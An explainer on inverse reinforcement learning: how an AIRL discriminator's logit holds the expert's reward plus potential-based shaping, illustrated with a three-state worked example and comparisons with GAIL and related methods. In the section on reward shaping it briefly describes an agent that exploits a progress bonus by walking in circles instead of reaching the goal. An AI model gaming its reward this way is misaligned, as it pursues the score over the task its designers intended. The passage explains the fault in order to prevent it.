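# Recovering rewards from a discriminator: the logit as reward plus shaping, and transfer to new environments

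## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring which rewards an agent is pursuing from records of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step of a task, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, someone records an expert doing the task, and an algorithm looks for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour.

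Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the problem of inferring a reward from behavior in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They cite Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of optimal control policies could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function, and economists who tried in the 1970s to infer utility functions from observed choices. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

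Some later methods learn the reward indirectly, by training a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from a learning agent's while the agent learns to make the two indistinguishable. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, a method whose classifier contains an estimate of the expert's reward as a separate component. Explaining why a classifier would contain a reward requires some vocabulary from decision theory and one fact about experts who act slightly at random.

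### Decisions, rewards and values

The usual formal description of a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r(s,a), a discount factor γ, and the dynamics T(s'|s,a), the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and π_E is the expert's policy.

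The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about 0.35 times as much as the same reward now. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from some point on.

Three quantities rank situations and choices by their expected return. The value V(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows its policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever its policy recommends, and follows the policy afterwards. One equation ties them together:

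Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) V(s')

The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the reward for the step plus the discounted value of the next state. The advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than the state's value. A star, as in V∗, Q∗ and A∗, marks the quantities for an optimal policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes an "inference culture", which tries to recover people's objectives from data, from a "control culture", which takes the objective as given and computes a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to recover objectives, as economists do, but uses the notation of control engineers.

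### Soft optimality

An agent that only maximises expected return has no need to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Its behaviour is therefore poor evidence about its reward. If the expert takes the same action every time, we learn that this action is best but not by how much. A single mistake would also rule out every reward under which that action was suboptimal, including the true one.

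Much of the IRL literature therefore assumes that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. The entropy of a policy in a state, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. It is zero if the agent always does the same thing and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it flips a fair coin between two actions. All logarithms here are natural. The temperature λ scales the bonus. An agent that maximises the reward plus this scaled bonus is called soft-optimal, and its policy has a simple form that takes a few lines to derive.

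In state s the soft-optimal agent chooses its probabilities to maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) [Q∗(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)]

where Q∗ already includes the entropy bonuses of later steps. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot help. That forces the bracket to have the same size for every action. The sum is a weighted average of the brackets, so their common size is the maximum itself, which is V∗(s). Hence Q∗(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = V∗(s), and at temperature 1

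π(a|s) = exp(Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s))

Because the probabilities add up to one, it also follows that V∗(s) = log Σ_a exp Q∗(s,a).

Taking logarithms of the soft-optimal policy gives log π(a|s) = A∗(s,a), so the log-probability of an action is its soft advantage. Most of the theory of AIRL depends on this identity. It follows that soft advantages are never positive, since log-probabilities never are. V∗ includes the bonus for randomising, so it is higher than the Q∗ of any single action whenever the agent has more than one action available.

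Cao and colleagues note that a soft-optimal agent takes every action with some positive probability, that raising the temperature flattens its choices while lowering it towards zero recovers the ordinary optimum, and that adding a constant to the reward doesn't change its choices. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that setting the expert's temperature λ to 1 loses no generality, because it only fixes the unit of reward.

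Researchers justify modelling a real expert as soft-optimal in at least two ways. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the entropy bonus as a model of error that lets an algorithm read a demonstrator's poor choices as random mistakes, with worse mistakes being rarer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe economic models that lead to the same formula. In these models, each person picks the best action without any randomness, but the researcher observes only some of their reasons. If the unobserved part follows a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), choices look random to the researcher and follow exactly the soft-optimal probabilities. Rawat and Rust find this account more natural because it is unclear to them why people should care about the entropy of their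 own policy.

The mathematics is the same under both accounts, and both make a strong assumption about the form of the noise. A driver who consistently misjudges one kind of junction isn't soft-optimal for her true goals, so the link between log-probability and advantage does not hold for her.

### An example with three states

A small example, which Fu and colleagues use in an appendix with γ = 1 and no temperature, is enough to follow most of the argument. There are three states, S, A and B. In S the agent can take action a, which leads to A, or action b, which leads to B. From A and from B the only move is back to S. The agent collects a reward of 0 in S, +1 in A and −1 in B, on the step in which it acts there. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature 1. (The plain letter A names a state; A∗(s,a) remains the advantage.)

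In A and B there is no choice and so no entropy bonus, which gives

V∗(A) = 1 + 0.9 V∗(S) and V∗(B) = −1 + 0.9 V∗(S).

In S the reward is zero, so each action is worth the discounted value of the state it leads to:

Q∗(S,a) = 0.9 V∗(A) = 0.9 + 0.81 V∗(S)

Q∗(S,b) = 0.9 V∗(B) = −0.9 + 0.81 V∗(S)

We substitute these into V∗(S) = log(exp Q∗(S,a) + exp Q∗(S,b)) and take the common term 0.81 V∗(S) out of the logarithm. This leaves 0.19 V∗(S) = log(e^0.9 + e^−0.9) ≈ 1.053, so V∗(S) ≈ 5.54, V∗(A) ≈ 5.99 and V∗(B) ≈ 3.99. These values determine the expert's policy in S.

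| Action in S | Leads to | Q∗ | Advantage | Expert's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | A | 5.39 | −0.15 | 0.858 |
| b | B | 3.59 | −1.95 | 0.142 |

The expert heads for the good state about 86 per cent of the time. From these frequencies alone, an observer can compute the gap between the two Q-values, which at a temperature of 1 is log(0.858/0.142) ≈ 1.8. The gap comes from the two-point difference in reward between A and B, discounted by one step. With the same rewards, the expert would choose action a 97 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 71 per cent of the time at a temperature of 2.

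How consistently a soft-optimal expert prefers one action to another indicates how much better that action is. Cao and colleagues note that with a long enough record, one can estimate both the policy and the dynamics by counting, so the hard step is getting from the policy to the reward. Differences between Q-values combine immediate and later rewards, and many reward functions fit the same demonstrations perfectly.

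### Why not copy the expert

If the policy can be recovered by counting, the reason for learning a reward needs explaining. Behavioural cloning fits a policy directly to recorded state-action pairs, which is an ordinary prediction problem. Rawat and Rust observe that it does not require the expert to be optimal for anything. IRL does need such an assumption, and it takes more computation. They describe it as a search that repeatedly solves the whole decision process until it finds a reward whose optimal behaviour resembles the recorded behaviour.

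Learning the reward, rather than only copying the policy, helps when the environment changes. Suppose we swap the two exits in the three-state example, so that a leads to B and b to A. A copy of the expert's policy still takes a with probability 0.858, which now leads to the bad state. An agent that has the reward (0 in S, +1 in A, −1 in B) can solve the new problem and will take b with probability 0.858. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

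Fu and colleagues built a version of this in simulation. A point mass has to reach a goal in a small maze, and the experimenters move the wall between training and testing, so the agent has to go around the right side instead of the left. A reward that is high near the goal and doesn't depend on the path still guides the agent to the goal.

The same need arises outside simulators. Hao and colleagues give the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a car that must then drive in city streets, where the dynamics, discount factor or temperature may differ. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) defines the aim of IRL as recovering rewards that transfer across environments with different dynamics. Economists wanted transferable estimates earlier. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues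 estimated Danish car owners' preferences under very high taxes on new cars, then used them to predict behaviour under lower taxes. Past variation in the tax was too small for a model that only summarised behaviour to make this prediction.

Rewards are also hard to write by hand. Gleave and Toyer note that even a robot inserting a peg into a hole needs a non-trivial reward function if it works from camera images. The largest published application of reward learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Recommendations from this function improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

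Using a learned reward in a new environment, however, means running reinforcement learning again, which requires a simulator or a place where early mistakes do no harm. It also has to be the right reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL inherently ill-posed because several rewards may induce the same optimal policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) tested transfer to a new environment and found that a cloned policy could behave quite meaninglessly there. But planning there with an arbitrary reward that fitted the demonstrations also gave a policy that bore little relation to the expert's. The argument for learning rewards instead of copying policies therefore holds only to the extent that one can identify the expert's reward, or an equivalent one, among all those that fit.

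### Classifiers and logits

A binary classifier takes an item and returns the probability D that it belongs to the first of two classes. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, log D − log(1 − D). It is 0 when D is 0.5, about 2.2 when D is 0.9 and about −2.2 when D is 0.1, and it can take any real value. Logistic regression models the logit with a formula, which may be a weighted sum of a few measurements or a neural network, and converts it to a probability with D = 1/(1 + exp(−logit)). Fitting adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty, which is −log D for an item of the first class and −log(1 − D) for an item of the second. The penalty is much larger for confident errors. It is 4.6 when the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.01, and 0.7 when it gives 0.5.

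Now suppose the items are choices in state S. Half come from the expert and half from an untrained agent that picks a or b with equal probability. In a thousand choices each, the expert picks a about 858 times and the agent about 500 times, so the best classifier puts the probability that a came from the expert at 858/1,358 ≈ 0.63, which is a logit of 0.54. For b, the probability is 142/642 ≈ 0.22 and the logit is −1.26.

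The two logits differ by 1.8, the same as the gap between the expert's Q-values, although the training used no reward. But if the agent improves until it acts exactly like the expert, D becomes one half for both actions and both logits become zero, while the expert's reward stays the same. The logits evidently carry some information about the reward, mixed with the agent's current policy and the dynamics of the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. What can we learn about the expert's reward from a classifier trained only to tell the expert from the agent?

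## What the logit of an expert-versus-agent classifier contains

The logits of 0.54 and −1.26 came from comparing how often the expert and the untrained agent made each choice. The best possible classifier makes the same comparison for any kind of item. Let p_E(x) be the probability that an item from the expert's records is x, and p_π(x) the same probability for the agent's records. If half the items come from each side, the average penalty on item x is proportional to

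−p_E(x) log D(x) − p_π(x) log(1 − D(x))

At the lowest point the derivative with respect to D(x) is zero, so p_E(x)/D(x) = p_π(x)/(1 − D(x)). Solving for D gives

D∗(x) = p_E(x) / (p_E(x) + p_π(x))

and so

log D∗(x) − log(1 − D∗(x)) = log p_E(x) − log p_π(x)

The best logit is therefore the logarithm of the item's density in the expert data divided by its density in the agent data. Uchibe (2017), in *Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression*, built a reward-learning method on this fact and notes that a ratio of two densities is often easier to estimate than a single density. He also corrects for data sets of unequal size, since having two expert items for every agent item, for example, adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to every logit.

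### Why the dynamics drop out

In IRL an item is usually a transition: a state, the action taken in it and the state that follows. Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, write its probability as a product of three factors. The first is the occupancy d(s), which is how often the policy visits s. The second is the probability of the action, and the third is the probability of the next state. For the expert the product is d_E(s) π_E(a|s) T(s'|s,a), and for the agent it is d_π(s) π(a|s) T(s'|s,a). The factor T is the same in both, so it cancels in the ratio, leaving

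log D∗ − log(1 − D∗) = log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log (d_E(s)/d_π(s))

The classifier therefore needs samples from the environment but no model of it. Once s and a are known, s' provides no further information about whether the expert or the agent was acting. The cancellation requires the expert and the agent to act under the same dynamics. If the expert controlled a real robot and the agent trained in an imperfect simulator, a term comparing the two dynamics would remain in the logit, which would then partly measure the simulator's errors.

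The last term, the occupancy term, did not arise in the earlier example, which compared only choices made in S. Suppose now that the classifier receives every step, including the forced moves from A and B back to S. The agent again picks a or b with equal probability. Both the agent and the expert return to S on every second step, so they occupy S equally often. The expert spends about 43 per cent of its steps in A and 7 per cent in B, while the agent spends 25 per cent in each.

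| Step | log π_E − log π | log (d_E/d_π) | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 |
| S, action b | −1.26 | 0 | −1.26 |
| A, back to S | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B, back to S | 0 | −1.26 | −1.26 |

There is no choice of action in A or B, so the policies cannot differ there. The logits are still the same as in S, but they come entirely from the occupancy term. They happen to have the same signs as the true rewards, +1 in A and −1 in B, so they are easy to mistake for rewards.

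That reading fails for a different agent. If the agent picks a 95 per cent of the time, more often than the expert's 86 per cent, the logit in A becomes log(0.858/0.95) ≈ −0.10 and the logit in B becomes log(0.142/0.05) ≈ 1.04. The good state now has the lower logit, although the expert and its rewards have not changed. A positive logit in a state with one action means only that the expert visits that state more often than this agent does.

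### Filling in the agent's policy

One of the four quantities in the logit needs no estimating. The program that runs the agent has to compute π(a|s) in order to choose actions, so its value is available for every step in the records, including the expert's. The discriminator in AIRL, which is the classifier that separates expert from agent, uses this value directly:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

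Here f is a function with adjustable weights, usually a neural network. Dividing D by 1 − D gives exp f(s,a)/π(a|s), so the logit is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Training adjusts only f, while the program supplies log π(a|s) as a number. Matching this expression to the best logit shows what f has to become for a given agent:

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log (d_E(s)/d_π(s))

The agent's action probabilities have disappeared from the target. The agent now affects f only through the states it visits. When the agent comes to behave exactly as the expert does, the occupancy term is zero as well. At this equilibrium D is one half for every transition and the logit is zero everywhere, but f is not zero. As Fu and colleagues show in their appendix, setting D to one half forces exp f to equal π_E(a|s), so

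f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A∗(s,a)

The second equality holds for a soft-optimal expert at temperature 1. The table compares the true reward in the three-state example with the best f for the uniform agent and the best f at equilibrium.

| Step | True reward | Best f, uniform agent | Best f, equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| A, back to S | +1 | 0.54 | 0 |
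| B, back to S | −1 | −1.26 | 0 |

In S, f has the right value from the start because the agent and the expert visit S equally often. In A and B, f changes as the agent improves and ends at zero, so it then doesn't contain the rewards of +1 and −1 in the states where the expert collected them. Their effect appears one step earlier, in S, as the gap of 1.8 between the two actions.

The equilibrium f is still a valid reward for this environment. Suppose a new soft-optimal agent receives f = log π_E as its reward, and assume that every state has value zero. Then Q(s,a) = f(s,a), and V(s) = log Σ_a exp f(s,a) = log Σ_a π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0, which is consistent with the assumption. The agent's policy is therefore exp(Q − V) = π_E. The agent reproduces the expert, but it does so because f scores each action by how likely the expert is to take it. Fu and colleagues call such a reward heavily entangled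 with the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and they split f into a reward term and a shaping term to remove the entanglement.

The first equality, f = log π_E, holds for any expert, but only for steps that appear in the data. For an action the expert never takes, the best f is minus infinity, and a real network will output some large negative number instead. The second equality fails for an expert who isn't soft-optimal, such as the driver who misjudges junctions, and her mistakes would appear in f as though they were preferences.

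### What a classifier without this structure keeps

GAIL, AIRL's best-known predecessor, leaves the policy out of the classifier. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants to imitate an expert should first learn a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) and then run reinforcement learning on it. GAIL instead trains an ordinary classifier on state-action pairs and trains the agent to fool it.

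They prove that this amounts to matching occupancies. A policy's occupancy of a state-action pair is the discounted frequency with which the policy produces that pair. Only one policy can produce a given set of occupancies, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancies has the expert's policy. Up to a constant, the best classifier's score measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of occupancies, which is zero only when they are identical, and the agent tries to reduce this divergence. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still states GAIL's objective in these terms, with an entropy bonus added.

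This works well for imitation. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, scoring performance on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried, while behavioural cloning never scored above 0.6. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed less data than GAIL.

When the agent matches the expert, the best classifier outputs one half for every state and action. It is then of little use as a reward, because a constant reward gives a new agent no reason to prefer one action over another. Fu and colleagues reject GAIL's classifier as a reward for this reason. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* includes GAIL in its section on IRL but adds that GAIL does not fully belong there, because it does not recover the reward function.

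There is a small exception when GAIL's objective includes an entropy bonus with positive weight λ. The agent then settles on a policy slightly more random than the expert's, and the classifier's output stays slightly off one half to balance the bonus. In principle, one could divide this offset by λ and read it as a reward. But Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on every task except the reaching one, where they used 0.001, and with so small a λ, ordinary training error would probably hide the offset.

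An ideal GAIL classifier and an ideal AIRL classifier have the same logit for the same agent, apart from sign conventions. Adding log π(a|s) to GAIL's logit gives f. At equilibrium GAIL's logit is zero, so f equals log π(a|s), the log of the learned policy. Taken whole, f therefore contains nothing about the expert at equilibrium that GAIL's final policy lacks. The structure of f is useful only when something else separates the reward inside f from the rest.

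### From logistic regression and whole trajectories to single transitions

Two lines of work led to AIRL's classifier. Uchibe's came first, and *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (2016) is the conference version of his 2017 paper. He assumes an agent that chooses the probabilities of the next state directly and pays a penalty for departing from some baseline behaviour b. Under that assumption, the log ratio of the expert's next-state probabilities to the baseline's has a simple form:

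(1/β) log (π_E(s'|s)/b(s'|s)) = q(s) + γV(s') − V(s)

Here q is the part of the reward that depends only on the state, V is the value function, and β is an inverse temperature. The right-hand side is a reward plus a difference of values, the form AIRL later gave to f. Uchibe fits it with logistic regression, using one classifier on states alone to estimate the occupancy ratio and a second on pairs of successive states to estimate the rest.

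In tests on six Atari video games, Uchibe avoided the first classifier. He recorded 1.5 million frames of human play, and in each recorded state he also took a random action and saved the result. The human data and the baseline data therefore contained the same states, which made the occupancy term zero. Uchibe acknowledges that this sampling is not always possible in real applications, because it requires returning the system to any chosen state.

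Because the baseline never changes, Uchibe's method can fit its classifiers without running reinforcement learning in between. Fu and colleagues see this as a weakness, arguing that improving the agent alongside the reward is crucial for performance because the agent then produces more informative comparisons.

The other line starts from generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images or other data and a second learns to tell them from real examples. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to whole trajectories, which are complete records of a run. In its model of IRL, an expert produces a trajectory τ with probability exp(−c(τ))/Z, where c is the trajectory's total cost. The partition function Z, the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories,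 is the hard part to compute.

Finn and colleagues put this model inside the classifier. If q(τ) is the probability that the agent produces the trajectory,

D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ))

Finn et al. describe this step as "filling in" the known value of q(τ), the agent's trajectory density. It changes an ordinary classifier only by subtracting log q(τ) before the final sigmoid. They prove that the Z that minimises the classifier's loss is an estimate of the true partition function, that with this Z the classifier's gradient with respect to the cost is the IRL gradient, and that the agent's loss is its expected cost minus its entropy, plus a constant. The best form of this classifier does not depend on the agent, which they expected to make training more stable.

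A trajectory's logit has the theoretical advantage of containing no occupancy term. A trajectory's probability is the probability of its first state multiplied by the action and transition probabilities at each step. If the expert and the agent have the same initial-state distribution, the first-state and transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the logit is the sum over all steps of log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s).

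That sum also causes the trouble. Suppose a run of the three-state example includes 50 choices in S and the agent is uniform. Each choice adds 0.54 or −1.26 to the logit. The agent's own runs then have an average logit of about −18 with a standard deviation of about 6.4, while the expert's runs average about +14. The best classifier is almost certain about nearly every run, but its output gives very little information about which of the agent's hundred steps to change, since all of them get the same score.

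The estimate of Z suffers for the same reason. It relies on importance sampling, which averages over one distribution using weighted samples from another, here with weights exp(−c(τ))/q(τ). Near the true cost, two of the agent's runs whose logits differ by one standard deviation have weights that differ by a factor of nearly 600, so a few runs dominate the average. Finn and colleagues warn that the variance is very high when the agent's runs fail to cover the trajectories the expert favours, so they mix demonstrations into the sample. A trajectory classifier also has fewer examples to learn from, since fifty demonstrations give it only fifty expert examples.

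Finn and colleagues reported no experiments with the method. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it failed on every imitation task but the simplest. On a simulated four-legged "ant" task, the method scored 461, against 1,239 for AIRL, 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert. Fu and colleagues found that a classifier trained on trajectories overfits easily and gives the agent a poor signal to learn from.

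AIRL keeps the filled-in policy but classifies single steps instead of whole trajectories, so q(τ) becomes π(a|s). Each step then receives its own logit, and fifty demonstrations of a thousand steps would supply 50,000 expert examples. However, the occupancy term comes back, and AIRL's classifier can represent it only in f. Uchibe and Doya train a separate classifier for the occupancy ratio and show that AIRL's discriminator is the special case in which the logarithm of that ratio is set to zero. In a robot-arm reaching task, they found the second classifier vital when the learner and expert started from different states.

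### The training loop and the agent's reward

AIRL begins with recorded trajectories from the expert, an untrained agent and an untrained discriminator. It then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and the program records its trajectories.
2. Logistic regression updates the discriminator to separate the expert's transitions from the agent's.
3. The program computes a reward for each transition, log D − log(1 − D).
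4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the agent's policy to collect more of this reward.

Any policy optimiser will do for the last step. Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. The agent's reward is the logit itself, so

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

The average of −log π(a|s) over the agent's own choices is the entropy of its policy. An agent that maximises the expected sum of the reward f − log π(a|s) therefore maximises f plus an entropy bonus at temperature 1, even if its optimiser has no entropy setting. This is the soft-optimal objective that the theory assumes.

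This matters in practice because many optimisers add their own entropy bonus. Adding a bonus with weight 0.1 to the logit reward raises the effective temperature to 1.1. With f held at log π_E in the three-state example, the agent would then choose a about 84 per cent of the time instead of 86. The widely used open-source library imitation uses f − log π in its classifier but gives the agent only the network's output f as its reward. The optimiser must then supply the entropy bonus, and only a weight of 1 reproduces the objective in the AIRL paper.

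### When the classifier's gradient is the gradient of IRL

Training a classifier would be an odd way to learn a reward if its updates did not resemble those of an established method. Fu and colleagues compare them with maximum causal entropy IRL, which chooses the reward weights θ that make the demonstrations most probable under the assumption of a soft-optimal expert. For undiscounted tasks, the gradient of that probability's logarithm is

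Σ_t ( E_expert[∂r_θ/∂θ] − E_soft-optimal[∂r_θ/∂θ] )

where the first average runs over the expert's steps, and the second over the steps that a soft-optimal agent would take if r_θ were its reward. The update raises the reward on what the expert does and lowers it on what the current reward would lead an agent to do. It stops when the two agree. The second average is the reason IRL has to solve the decision process repeatedly.

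For a logistic classifier, each item pushes the weights by its error times the derivative of its logit. Since log π(a|s) is fixed while the discriminator trains, the derivative of the logit is the derivative of f, and the update follows

E_expert[(1 − D) ∂f/∂θ] − E_agent[D ∂f/∂θ]

Suppose the agent has fully adapted to the current f, so that exp f(s,a) = π(a|s). Then D is one half for every state-action pair, and the discriminator's gradient becomes ½(E_expert[∂f/∂θ] − E_agent[∂f/∂θ]). If the agent is soft-optimal for the current reward, this is the IRL gradient with f in place of the reward, and the factor of one half only changes the step size.

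Fu and colleagues give a longer argument that also covers cases where D is not one half. They treat the mixture of expert and agent transitions as an importance sample for the soft-optimal agent. They approximate that agent's frequency of taking a in s by exp f(s,a) times the learning agent's frequency of visiting s. They conclude that the gradients match "when π maximizes the policy objective", because the approximation is then correct.

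That condition is slightly too weak. Adding 1 to f for every state and action in a task of fixed length leaves the best policy unchanged, since every run gains the same total, but exp f then sums to 2.72 over the actions in each state instead of 1. D becomes 0.73 on every step, and the classifier's update puts nearly three times as much weight on the agent's steps as on the expert's. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, give the fuller condition that f and π must be the soft-optimal advantage function and the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. This rules out the added constant, because the exponential of a soft-optimal advantage function sums to 1 in each state.

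Neither version of the condition requires the agent to match the expert. In the three-state example, the condition holds when the agent is uniform and f is log ½ for both actions in S and zero in A and B. D is then one half everywhere, although the best classifier would do better. For each choice made in S, the update raises f for action a by ½(0.858 − 0.5) ≈ 0.18, times the learning rate, and lowers f for action b by the same amount. It raises f equally for the step out of A, which the expert also takes more often than the agent.

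The condition requires the agent to be fully trained on the latest f before each discriminator update. AIRL updates the policy only once per round, so the equivalence is approximate during training, which affects the reward if training stops early. Both proofs also assume no discounting, but the experiments and the final form of AIRL's discriminator use a discount factor. The argument therefore supports treating the classifier as an approximation to IRL near the end of successful training, but it is weaker evidence about the f learned earlier.

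### Differences in notation

Authors disagree on which outcome D stands for, and "logit" is also ambiguous. Some use it for f, the network's output, and others for f − log π, which determines the classifier's probability. The documentation of the imitation library uses the second sense, and the library returns this difference from a function whose name specifies that high values indicate the expert. With the uniform agent, the two quantities differ by 0.69 for each action in S. Using the wrong one as the reward would either omit the entropy bonus or count it twice.

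| Source | High D indicates | log D − log(1 − D) | The agent's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Ermon | agent | the network's own output | lowers log D |
| Finn and colleagues | expert | −c(τ) − log Z − log q(τ) | lowers log(1 − D) − log D |
| Fu and colleagues | expert | f − log π | raises log D − log(1 − D) |
| Uchibe and Doya, AIRL case | agent | log π − f | lowers log D − log(1 − D) |

Restatements sometimes change the original convention. *Learning Sparse Rewarded Tasks from Sub-Optimal Demonstrations* (2020) presents GAIL with D high for the expert, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's choice. The AIRL paper's own background section gives the trajectory reward as log(1 − D) − log D, which with that paper's D would reward the agent for being classified as the agent. The algorithm and the appendix use the correct sign.

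Values at equilibrium show whether a formula or program computes f or f − log π. At equilibrium, f − log π is zero on every step, while f is negative wherever the expert has a choice of actions and zero only where it has a single action available.

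## Potential-based shaping, and why demonstrations leave it undetermined

In the three-state example, the true reward and the equilibrium f differ on every step, yet a soft-optimal agent given either one takes action a about 86 per cent of the time. The theory of reward shaping explains how two different scores can produce the same behaviour. Programmers often add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster, but some bonuses teach the wrong behaviour. For example, an agent that earns a bonus for every move towards a goal, and loses nothing for moving away, can collect more by walking in circles than by reaching the goal. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several such "bugs" to the form of the bonus and worked out which form is safe.

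### The shaping theorem

Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Potential-based shaping replaces the reward r with

r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, r and r' have the same optimal policies for any dynamics and any Φ.

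The proof adds up the extra rewards along a run s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on:

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t [γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The amount the agent receives for entering a state cancels with the amount subtracted one step later for leaving it, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrinks to zero. Every run from s_0 therefore has its return changed by the same −Φ(s_0), and Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for every policy, including the optimal one. Since Φ(s) does not depend on the action, the ranking of the actions in s is unchanged. The same cancellation means the agent gains nothing from shaping by walking in circles.

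*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a converse. Any change other than shaping or multiplying the reward by a positive number may make an optimal policy suboptimal, unless one assumes something further about the decision process. Fu and colleagues take this to mean that shaping is the only safe class of changes when the dynamics are unknown. In a single known environment, more changes are harmless.

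### What is left over when a run ends

The cancellation is incomplete if the run stops, because the potential of the last state is never subtracted. Suppose the three-state task ends as soon as the agent reaches A or B, with a reward of +1 or −1 on arrival. Now add a potential of 3 in B and 0 elsewhere. Action b earns −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, which beats the 1 that a earns, so the shaped reward leads the agent to the wrong state. In the endless version, the 3 would be subtracted when the agent left B, one step later and with the same discount, so the agent would still prefer a.

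For this reason, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states, which the agent never leaves and where it collects no reward. Time limits cause a milder version of the problem. With γ = 0.99, the leftover potential has a weight of 0.00004 when the agent is 1,000 steps from the limit and 0.37 at 100 steps, but 0.90 at ten steps.

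### The soft case

Shaping leaves soft-optimal policies unchanged as well. The entropy bonus depends only on the policy's own probabilities, so the return including bonuses also shifts by −Φ(s_0) for every policy. The formula for the soft value at temperature 1 gives the same answer:

log Σ_a exp(Q∗(s,a) − Φ(s)) = V∗(s) − Φ(s)

Shaping lowers Q∗ and V∗ by the same amount, so their difference and the policy exp(Q∗ − V∗) don't change. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues proved this in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and knew of no earlier derivation. They wanted to speed up learning on a new task by using the value function of a solved task as the potential.

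The potential Φ = V∗ is especially important for classifiers. With deterministic dynamics, it gives the shaped reward r + γV∗(s') − V∗(s), which is the soft advantage. In the example, this is 0 + 0.9 × 5.99 − 5.54 ≈ −0.15 for action a and 1 + 0.9 × 5.54 − 5.99 ≈ 0 for the step out of A. These are the values of f at equilibrium, so f is the true reward shaped by the expert's value function.

### One reward for every value function

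The shaping theorem shows that many rewards share a policy, and Cao and colleagues determined exactly which ones. Their Theorem 1 starts from a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, a discount factor below 1 and a temperature λ. For any function v of the state whatsoever, there is exactly one reward,

r_v(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s' T(s'|s,a) v(s') + v(s)

that has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its value function.

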